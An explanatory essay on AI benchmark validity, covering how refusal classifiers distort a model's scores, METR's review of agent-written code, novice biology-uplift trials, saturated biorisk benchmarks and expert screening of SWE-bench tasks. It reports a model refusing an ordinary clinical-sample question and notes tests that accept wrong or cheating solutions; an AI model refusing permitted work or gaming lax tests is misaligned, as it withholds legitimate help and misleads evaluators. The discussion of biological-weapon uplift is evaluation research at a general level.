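Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Fable 5 never received the prompts they flagged. Testers using Anthropic's API got a refusal instead, and could either count the task as failed or send it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that testers using the company's coding tool had to search separate log entries to find out which model had answered.

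The rule for scoring refusals could decide the result. Vals AI, a testing company, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, the second highest on the company's list. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, in 94th place. Neither score measures Fable 5's own ability, because the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one treats refusals as wrong answers. On the company's overall index, the same change of rule lowered the score by only 0.22 points, so anyone who read only the average would have missed the drop on GPQA Diamond.

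Agents' Last Exam separately scored the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone, and Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them. This avoids mixing two models' results, but the classifiers had diverted tasks they flagged as biology or cybersecurity, so the remaining tasks reveal least about the abilities that a risk assessor most wants to know about. The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts for 30 days, and the foundation would not expose its private puzzles.

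Refusals can make a stronger model look weaker than its predecessor. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models one question about preparing clinical samples, and a molecular biologist graded their reports. Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and the best open-weight models scored 85%. Opus 5.5 refused, with a notice that it was "more capable" and had "stronger safeguards as a result". A benchmark that scores refusals as zero would rank it last. This was one question with one grader, but the notice describes safeguards getting stricter as models improve, which could distort many biology scores.

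How to treat refusals in a risk decision depends on what the developer wants to know. A refusal isn't evidence that a model lacks an ability, so a developer deciding whether the model needs safeguards has to test it with them switched off. The safeguards need to be on only when the developer is testing whether they work. Outside testers usually can't switch them off, so the low scores they report on dangerous subjects shouldn't reassure anyone about the underlying model.

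### What a score is taken to stand for

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quantity that can't be observed directly, such as reasoning ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the construct it is meant to measure.

A benchmark with sound tasks can still fall short in several ways. Its tasks may leave out important parts of the ability, which is a lack of content validity. Epoch AI makes this criticism of SWE-bench Verified, which mainly tests fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects. A benchmark's scores may fail to predict performance in real settings, which is a lack of predictive or ecological validity. Scores should also agree with those on other tests of the same ability, and agree less with those on tests of different abilities. If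 scores on a test of laboratory skill rose and fell exactly with scores on a reading test, the laboratory test might be measuring reading.

Sound questions can still be a poor sample. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could answer them all correctly and still struggle to solve the same problems with large numbers.

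Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on benchmarks, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, to see how common such weaknesses are. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers to 522, from which 29 experts chose the 445 and reviewed them. Of these papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some 12% took all their tasks from data that was easy to get, and another 27% took some of their tasks from such data. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

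About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. These figures describe what researchers reported, so a benchmark without such evidence may still measure its subject well. They are also approximate, since agreement between two experts coding the same papers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample ends in 2024 and covers language model benchmarks in general, not just tests of dangerous abilities. But comparison with real settings is the most important evidence for a risk decision, and most of the papers lacked it. Collecting it takes people who can judge the real work.

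### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR collected this kind of evidence for programming in its *Research Update* (2025). It tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own programmers had averaged 1.3 hours per task. The agent passed the original programmers' automatic tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then examined 15 of the solutions by hand and judged that none could be merged into the project as it stood.

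Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests, so the relevant comparison rests on very few cases. One of the four had a fault in its core function, which is an ordinary false accept. All four also lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, problems that the benchmark's tests were never meant to catch. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a solution usable, about a third of the time the original programmer took to do the whole task.

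The two projects had strict standards, METR's staff weren't their maintainers, and the agent's scaffold was basic. A larger study addressed some of these limitations. METR (2026) hired four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 solutions by five models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed some of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

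Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's on average, and about half of the solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The stronger tests that Yu and colleagues wrote for the same benchmark lowered scores by less than one point on average. Better tests can catch code that behaves wrongly, but many of the maintainers' objections were about style, length and the project's conventions.

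METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and it doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers revise their code after a review. Part of what looks like poor construct validity may therefore be weak elicitation. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

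How much the gap matters depends on the risk. Someone attacking a computer system needs code that works once and won't care whether it is documented, so the automatic score may be close to the truth. OpenAI's threshold for AI research, however, concerns an effect like giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. An assistant whose work needs another half hour of repair each time helps less than its test scores indicate.

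### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

The same question arises in biology, where a model that answers difficult written questions may or may not help a novice carry out the work. Two studies published in February 2026 tested people instead of models alone, and their results were very different.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems from eight benchmarks. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks where they could use language models and tasks where they had only ordinary web search. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

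Language models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in laboratory work with viruses, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts with web access scored 22.2%, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison.

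Models made no clear difference on one of the eight benchmarks, a virology design task. Everyone had received the published paper it was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left the models little to add. Novices using models also often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25%, while the best model scored 49% by itself. A benchmark that tests a model directly therefore measures what the model knows, which can be much more than a novice can get out of it.

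All of these tasks took place on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. Together, the tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, were from the same generation as those in the other study, and their safety classifiers were off.

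The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

| | Problems on a computer | Work in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Measure | Accuracy of answers | Completing all three core tasks |
| Web only | About 5% | 6.6% |
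| Web and language models | Over 17% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would probably have detected an effect as large as the one on written problems, but it might have missed a moderate one. Some results suggested a moderate effect. In growing human cells, 69% of the group with models succeeded, against 55% of the other group, and participants with models got further through almost every sequence of steps. Using a pooled analysis of the tasks, chosen after seeing the results, the team estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

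The result surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had expected 12% of the web group and 27% of the model group to finish. The range of their biological risk estimates narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

One explanation for why the models helped so much less in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing something and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which fits this explanation because a video can show how to hold a pipette. Hong and colleagues add that experts write benchmark questions in technical terms, while novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Among participants with access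 to models, 40% never uploaded an image.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, attributes more of the failures to wrong advice. One task required choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and joining them in the laboratory. The original study counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, of whom 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, so those who failed did not necessarily lack practical skill. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could work in their last attempt. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

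The 41% may be too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, choosing the pieces is done on a computer and takes no manual skill, and models that did well on biology benchmarks often chose wrongly, especially when the novices' prompts were poor. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger benefit. The 2025 result is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much those models helped novices, but much weaker evidence about current models.

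### Do developers' biology tests measure the danger?

Epoch AI raised many of these doubts in 2025, before either study was published. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined what eight developers had published about their tests.

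Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common benchmarks because its questions draw on practical experience. It was more doubtful about ProtocolQA, in which models look for mistakes planted in published laboratory procedures. Planted mistakes may not resemble real ones, and an attacker could look up the correct procedure. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench avoids the lookup problem to the extent that its procedures come from scientists' own work, but its mistakes are also planted.

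Outsiders could not judge many of the remaining tests. For instance, Anthropic set one warning threshold at five times the score that people achieved with the web alone. That score was 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic hadn't explained what scale allowed a score above 100%. Developers may withhold details to avoid helping attackers, but Epoch AI doubted that this explained every omission.

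Epoch AI also considered two objections from people who doubt that language models add much to the danger. Written tests don't measure manual skill, or whether someone can get a suitable laboratory and materials without being noticed. Epoch AI found some merit in both objections, but thought the importance of manual skill was somewhat overstated, because expert virologists didn't rank it far above other obstacles. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so people's inexperience offers little protection against it.

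The laboratory trial supports part of that argument. More than half of the novices who had only the web managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be difficult because sterile technique usually requires a teacher. The low completion rate for the whole sequence is evidence against it. The trial didn't test whether novices could get access to a laboratory, since the organisers supplied the equipment and materials. Its results would therefore overstate what a novice could do alone, but the eight-week limit would make them understate what a determined attacker could do with more time.

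Epoch AI concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, but that Anthropic had still been largely justified in adding protections. These judgements are compatible because such a benchmark is more informative when a model fails. A model that can't answer written questions about virology is unlikely to guide someone through the work, but answering them correctly doesn't show that it can.

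### How saturation removes a test's power to rule a danger out

For several years, companies relied on models doing worse than experts on biology benchmarks to help rule out risk, according to a METR post (2026) by a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial. By early 2025, o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Models now beat experts on most such tests, so those tests can no longer help rule out risk.

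Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability, and that 95% of models with the ability pass the test. How much the developer can learn from a result then depends on the share of models without the ability that also pass.

| | Chance that a new model fails | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 20% of models without the ability pass | 65% | 1.5% | 54% |
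| Saturated: 90% of models without the ability pass | 9% | 11% | 21% |
| Early, but weak elicitation: only 60% of models with the ability pass | 72% | 11% | 43% |

When the test is new, a failure lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 1.5%. Once most models pass whether or not they have the ability, few fail, and a pass only raises the estimate from 20% to 21%, so the developer learns almost nothing. With weak elicitation, many models still fail, but a failure leaves an 11% chance of danger, so the developer may be more reassured than the result justifies.

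A benchmark can stop being useful for ruling out danger well before models reach full marks. Experts score only about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model can outscore them and still get most of the questions wrong. Once models outscore the experts, the benchmark still separates better models from worse ones, but a developer whose threshold for concern is the experts' score can no longer use it to rule out danger. This has happened with TroubleshootingBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored well above OpenAI's threshold.

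Harder benchmarks can restore some of that power if they come closer to the real work. OpenAI released BioBasicsBench in November 2026. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes the benchmark's 100 routine tasks, which are based on raw experimental data. It is meant to include failed experiments and unclear images, which tests built from the tidy figures in scientific papers may leave out. This improves the sample of tasks, but models still do the work on a computer, so the benchmark can't show whether a person could carry out the experiment.

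Laboratory trials can check what benchmark scores mean, and they cost less than one might expect. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, while estimates for the two best-known biology benchmarks are $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Time is the bigger obstacle. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. The researcher writing for METR proposes running trials about twice a year for this purpose, so that developers can keep using benchmarks to test each new model in between. This works only if a developer can still tighten safeguards when a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its benchmark scores indicated. Developers can't tighten safeguards on copies people have already downloaded, so the trial would have to come before any release of downloadable weights.

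## How do human experts check the tasks in a benchmark?

Experts check a benchmark by reading each task and asking whether the instructions are clear and the grader is fair. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench in 2024 and produced SWE-bench Verified. It published the instructions it gave annotators, their labels and the results, so other researchers can examine the method.

### How OpenAI screened SWE-bench

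OpenAI drew 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks at random and recruited 93 software developers with experience in Python to label them. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them as an entrance test, which every candidate had to pass and received detailed feedback on. The developers didn't need to know the projects in SWE-bench beforehand, but they had time to study each one.

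OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told each annotator to first open the original pull request and look over the fix. The annotator then read the issue, without following its links or reading the discussion below it, since a model would see neither. Finally, the annotator answered two questions, each with a score from 0 to 3.

| Score | Is the issue clear enough to attempt? | Would every reasonable solution pass the tests? |
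|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | The tests accept all possible solutions |
| 1 | There are gaps, but a sensible reading exists | The tests may miss some unusual solutions |
| 2 | The issue is vague and a solution could take several forms | The tests may miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or look for something else |

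Annotators had an example of each possible score. For instance, the scikit-learn task that requires an exact warning message was an example of a 2 for clarity and a 3 for tests. Annotators had to explain every score they gave in at least 100 characters and point to particular files or lines of code where relevant.

Annotators also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. They then noted whether any other major problem made the task unsuitable, with a free-text field for details, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

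Three people labelled each task separately. OpenAI removed a task if even one of them scored it 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem.

At least one annotator objected to the wording of 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests of 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. At least 31% of all tasks must therefore have drawn both objections. This overlap is unsurprising because both objections can describe the same mismatch between the issue and the tests. OpenAI kept all the remaining tasks estimated to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random to make 500.

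GPT-4o had scored 16% on the original benchmark with the best open-source scaffold, Agentless. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 33.2%.

Some of the discarded tasks could be solved. GPT-4o's 33.2% success rate on the remaining 31.7% of tasks accounts for only about 10.5 percentage points of its 16% score on the whole benchmark, so it must have solved roughly 8% of the tasks that OpenAI threw out. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably overzealous, and accepted this in return for more confidence in the tasks it kept.

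### Was the new benchmark merely easier?

Removing unfair tasks raises a model's score, but so does removing hard ones, and the screening removed a disproportionate number of long tasks. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) gives time estimates for all 1,699 tasks, which can be compared with those for the final 500. The last column is an estimate that accounts for the random selection at the end.

| Estimated time to fix | Share of the 1,699 tasks | Share of the final 500 | Tasks that survived screening |
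|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 39.2% | about 51% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 51.8% | about 31% |
| More than 1 hour | 22.2% | 9.0% | about 12% |

OpenAI compared results within each band of difficulty to find out whether this shift explained the higher scores. If the screening had only changed the mix of tasks, scores within each band would have stayed the same. Scores on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version designed to be easier, follow that pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose within the bands as well, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks.

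The table allows a second check. The share of tasks in the easiest band grew by a factor of 1.6, more than the share in any other band. If GPT-4o's success rate in every band had stayed the same, its overall score could have grown by at most that factor, from 16% to about 26%. It rose to 33.2%, and the extra seven points are unlikely to be due to chance.

Something other than the mix of bands must have raised the score, but that doesn't prove that the discarded tasks were unfair. OpenAI's filter could have removed the harder tasks within each band, since tasks in the same band vary a great deal. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), people took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes. They lacked the few hours of familiarity that the estimates assume, which probably explains part of the difference.

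There is some reason to think it did. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which reuses OpenAI's labels, reports that the original programmers' fixes changed 78 lines on average where all three annotators considered the tests inadequate, and 14 where all three considered them adequate. Larger fixes give the tests more unstated details to depend on, so those tests may well be unfair more often, but larger fixes also take more work.

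The time estimates may also understate how hard vague issues are. OpenAI told annotators to assume that someone had already clarified any issue that was too ambiguous to solve. A vague issue that a good programmer could work out with effort might therefore count as a 15-minute fix. Removing it would raise scores in the easiest band, even though solving it takes skill.

The within-band comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that OpenAI had only swapped long tasks for short ones. But it can't separate tasks that nobody could fairly solve from those that were harder than their labels indicated. It also provides almost no evidence about the longest tasks, because only three of the nearly 50 tasks in the original sample with estimates above four hours remain in SWE-bench Verified. A developer worried about models that work for long periods without supervision would most want to keep those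 tasks.

### How many objections should remove a task?

OpenAI's rule discards some sound tasks in order to catch more faulty ones. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and that each annotator catches 70% of the faulty tasks and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones. Suppose also that the annotators make mistakes independently, so if one misses a fault, the others are no more likely to miss it.

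If one objection removes a task, a faulty task stays in the benchmark only when all three annotators miss the fault. The chance of that is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so about 11 of the 400 faulty tasks remain. A sound task stays if nobody flags it. The chance of that is 0.85³, or 61%, so about 368 of the 600 sound tasks remain. The benchmark ends up with about 379 tasks, about 3% of them faulty, and has lost 39% of its sound tasks.

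If a task is removed only when at least two of the three annotators flag it, a faulty task survives when no more than one catches it. The chance of that is now 0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3², or 21.6%, which leaves 86 faulty tasks. But two annotators rarely flag the same sound task, so only 6% of the sound tasks are removed.

| What it takes to remove a task | Tasks kept | Faulty share of those kept | Sound tasks lost |
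|---|---|---|---|
| An objection from a single annotator working alone | 630 | 19% | 15% |
| An objection from any of three | 379 | 3% | 39% |
| Objections from two of three | 650 | 13% | 6% |
| Objections from all three | 861 | 31% | 0.3% |

The harsh rule is usually the better choice for comparing a score with a risk threshold. If a model can solve 80% of sound tasks and the remaining faulty tasks are impossible to pass, it would score about 78% under the harsh rule and 69% under majority vote. The harsh rule leaves fewer tasks, but this raises the standard error only from about 1.8 points to 2.1 if the sound tasks are lost at random. Losing mainly the longest ones is more serious because it changes what the benchmark measures, and the survival rates in OpenAI's campaign suggest that this happened.

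The published labels show how much OpenAI's reported fault rates for SWE-bench depended on the rule for combining annotators' judgments. At least one annotator objected to the tests in 61% of tasks, but *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* lists only about 320 tasks, or 19%, where all three did. The gap is proportionally wider for unclear wording, which at least one annotator flagged in 38% of tasks and all three flagged in less than 4%.

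Two later benchmarks reused OpenAI's criteria and lost a smaller share of their candidate tasks than SWE-bench, which lost 68%. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a collection of tasks from mobile apps, lost 134 of 541 (25%), and *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven programming languages, lost 824 of 2,456 (34%). These figures don't show that SWE-bench's candidates were two or three times as bad, because the share removed also depends on how annotators' labels are combined. In Multi-SWE-bench, two annotators had to agree on one label, so a single objection didn't automatically remove a task.

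### When reviewers share a blind spot

The worked example's least realistic assumption is that annotators make mistakes independently. With the example's error rates, all three annotators would miss the fault in about 18 of 1,699 tasks. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reread the tasks whose tests all three annotators had approved and removed 148 of about 660 from its dataset, mostly because the tests required an exact error message that the description never gave. The 148 include tasks dropped because the two people rereading them could not agree, so the number of faults that all three annotators missed may be somewhat lower.

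OpenAI had instructed annotators to look for tests that require error messages not given in the issue, and annotators sometimes objected to such tests. The task django-15869 is to mark an old feature as outdated, and its tests check the exact wording of the resulting warning. Annotators judged those tests inadequate. In other tasks, all three annotators accepted very similar requirements, perhaps because programmers routinely write such tests and they looked normal.

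Suppose that no annotator recognises one in ten of the faults, so they treat those tasks like sound ones, but that they still catch 70% of the other faults. Under the harsh rule, the share of faulty tasks in the finished benchmark rises from 3% to about 8.5%. Adding annotators can't bring it below about 6%, because each extra annotator discards tasks with unrecognised faults at the same rate as sound tasks. Finding these faults takes someone who looks at the tasks differently. In its 2026 re-audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found many faults that its annotators had missed.

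### Who is expert enough?

For some subjects, crowdworkers are not reliable enough to check the questions. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) checked multiple-choice questions from 12 benchmarks. Two researchers with experience of writing about such questions did the labelling, because earlier research had found that crowdworkers disagreed with experts on 25% of judgements about question quality.

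General expertise may not be enough for software either. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) describe applying OpenAI's criteria to 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym. The seven annotators were software engineering researchers at or near doctoral level, each with at least three years of professional programming experience, but they often needed up to two hours to find their way around a new project. They agreed most about tests in a week when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth, and least in a week spent on a project whose subject they didn't know well. Oliva and colleagues concluded that large-scale review is impractical without people who contribute to the projects.

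Long-time contributors to a project, by contrast, know how its error messages usually read and what its maintainers would want, so they may not notice when a description leaves these things out. One option is to have an outsider judge the description and a contributor judge whether the tests would reject good work.

### Should reviewers see the answer first?

OpenAI's annotators saw the actual fix before they rated how clear the issue was. Knowing the solution can easily make a description seem clearer than it is, and the labels suggest this may have happened. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* removed 34 tasks from its clarity data, mainly because all three annotators had rated the issue well specified even though key information was available only through an external link. The annotators may have learned that information from the fix, or followed the link against instructions.

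Reviewers need to see the reference answer at some point, because they can't find a mistake in it otherwise. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) split the review into two stages. Each item in their benchmark pairs a proposal for a machine-learning experiment, taken from a published paper, with a copy that contains a planted flaw, and a model must choose the sounder one. Human reviewers first made the same choice without knowing which proposal had the flaw, and wrote down their reasons. They then learned the intended answer and judged whether the item was valid, ambiguous or invalid.

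The reviewers judged 166 of the 210 items valid. Most of the items they rejected contained a real change to the experiment, but the reviewers weren't convinced that the change made the experiment worse. An item's author can easily overlook this kind of fault, because the author knows which version is supposed to be flawed. The study's weakness is that only one person reviewed each item, so nobody can tell how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

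A stricter approach is to have reviewers attempt the task themselves, which OpenAI's annotators were not required to do. If a competent person solves the problem as stated and the tests reject the solution, the task is clearly faulty. Attempting a task takes longer than reading it, though, and a failed attempt needs careful diagnosis, since the mistake may be the reviewer's. *RECON* (2026) is a benchmark of questions that require combining evidence from long documents. When people answered its questions to provide a human baseline, they missed 22. Two adjudicators who had not worked on those questions derived each answer from the evidence before comparing it with the reference answer. They traced 19 of the misses to human error and 3 to ambiguity, and found no wrong reference answers.

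Aggarwal and Hu asked two AI judges to find unfair tests in 138 tasks, and checked whether seeing the answer (the reference fix) changed their verdicts. Adding the fix changed 5 verdicts, while rerunning the judges without it changed 6. However, the two judges agreed more often when they saw the fix. This is mild evidence against a strong effect, but a small effect could go undetected in this sample, and people may be more prone to hindsight bias than these models are.

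### What the rubric asks, and what it leaves out

A rubric, the written guide that reviewers score by, affects which problems they look for. Under the heading "False Negatives", OpenAI asked annotators whether reasonable solutions would pass the tests, but not whether wrong solutions would pass too. A score of 3 covered tests that were too broad, but annotators who noticed that a test was easy to cheat could report it mainly in the free-text field, and OpenAI gave this as an example of what the field was for.

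This kind of screening lowers the false-reject rate but may barely change the false-accept rate. Suppose it cuts the false-reject rate in the earlier example from 30% to 3%, while the false-accept rate stays at 5%. Before screening, the benchmark understated the performance of every model that truly solved more than 14.3% of the tasks, whereas it now overstates the performance of every model that truly solves less than 62.5%. A model that truly solves 20% would score 18% before screening and 23.4% after.

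Yu and colleagues later found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified accept wrong solutions. A more balanced rubric would ask each reviewer to describe a correct solution the tests would reject and a wrong one they would accept.

Aggarwal and Hu already instruct their AI judges to do the first half of this. The judges must list everything the tests require, mark each requirement as stated, conventional or open, and describe a reasonable fix that would violate each open one. When Aggarwal and Hu replaced the detailed instructions with a single paragraph, the judges caught 72% of the tasks known to be unfair instead of 81%, and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound tasks instead of 3%. The increase in wrongly flagged tasks is only two tasks and could be chance, but the drop in unfair tasks caught was larger than the variation between two identical runs.

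Experts can also make many narrow judgements instead of one broad one. Balepur and colleagues took 19 rules from education research on writing exam questions, such as that a question should have one right answer and that the wrong options should be plausible. For each judgement, the annotator saw one rule with its definition and examples, and decided whether the question broke it. A second annotator checked 50 questions for each rule, and the two agreed more than 80% of the time. Narrow rules are easier to apply consistently, but a question that breaks one isn't always faulty. For instance, one rule forbids "none of the above" as an option, but some benchmarks include it on purpose to test whether a model will decline to choose.

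### Agreement between reviewers, and what to do without it

The percentage of tasks on which reviewers agree can make them look more consistent than they are. If two people each flag 5% of tasks at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, because both leave most tasks unflagged. Researchers therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which subtract the agreement expected by chance. On both measures, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

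Oliva and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.41 for OpenAI's labels on tests. For OpenAI's clarity labels, they report 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. The usual minimum alpha for relying on labels is about 0.67. Their own team never reached that minimum on SWE-Gym either, although it spent a week practising on OpenAI's published examples and met every week to discuss disagreements. Its weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for clarity and from slightly below zero to 0.39 for tests.

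How much low agreement matters depends on why the annotators disagree. The three imaginary annotators in the worked example would have an alpha of only about 0.31, yet the harsh rule still leaves a benchmark in which 97% of the tasks are sound. Each of them misses many faults, but they miss different ones, so their combined judgement is much better than any single one. A high alpha doesn't prove accuracy either, because annotators can all miss the same fault, as OpenAI's did when they all passed some tasks with unstated error messages.

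Measuring annotators' accuracy requires tasks whose correct labels are already known. OpenAI used 50 such tasks as an entrance test before the work began. *Multi-SWE-bench* also checked the finished work against reference labels written by a team of 14 experienced engineers, and required the annotators for each programming language to match at least 80% of them. These reference labels are also human judgements, so they can reflect the engineers' own blind spots.

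When reviewers disagree, there has to be a way to choose the final label. OpenAI says it used an automatic rule, although Oliva and colleagues state that it used a moderator. For *Multi-SWE-bench*, the two annotators reviewed each other's labels until they agreed. Such a discussion can correct a slip, but the more confident person may win, and the final label doesn't show that they disagreed. The adjudicators for *RECON* avoided both problems because they were new to the questions and worked out the answers before seeing the official ones.

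Taking the harshest label makes no sense for a question such as how long a task will take. *SWE-smith* (2025) uses OpenAI's difficulty labels to train a model that rates tasks. For these labels, it describes taking the answer that most annotators gave, or the middle one if all three differed.

### What a review costs

Oliva and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's labelling of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks took about 2,265 hours, or around 27 minutes per label and four and a half hours for each of the 500 tasks in the finished benchmark. Their own team spent 882 hours on 840 tasks, with two annotators per task, at an estimated cost of roughly $100 a task. At the same hourly rate, OpenAI's labelling would have cost around $215,000. All the annotators on Oliva and colleagues' team reported being worn out by the work.

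University exam questions take almost as much expert time to check. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), 17 experts with graduate degrees spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking questions. They kept 449, which is about two hours of work per question kept.

These sums are small compared with the $1.9 million cost of the laboratory trial of novices. But most of the software tasks would take an expert less than an hour to solve. A reviewer has to understand a task before judging its grader, so checking a task that takes several days to solve will cost far more, and fewer people will be qualified to do it.

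A developer who only wants to estimate how many tasks are faulty can save money by checking a sample. Ebadian and colleagues sampled a benchmark of 1,858 items, deliberately including many that the strongest models had failed. Reviewers judged 66% of the sampled items to be valid among those that all three leading models had missed, compared with 93% among those that at least two had solved. After weighting these groups by their share of the benchmark, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% of all items were valid, with a 95% confidence interval from 81% to 91%. Such an estimate helps a developer judge how far to trust a score and how much to move a threshold, but it doesn't identify faulty items outside the sample.

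## How many faults survive expert review, and can AI systems find them?

In 2024, OpenAI kept a task in SWE-bench Verified only if none of the three annotators who reviewed it raised a serious objection. Re-examining those tasks, as OpenAI did in February 2026, gives an idea of how many faults remain after a careful review. By July, Epoch AI had re-examined FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and OpenAI had audited SWE-Bench Pro. In all three audits, AI models helped decide which tasks people should look at again.

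### SWE-bench Verified: at least 82 faulty tasks in 500

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

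The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). The tests checked unstated details in 49 of the faulty tasks and unstated features in 26, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems.

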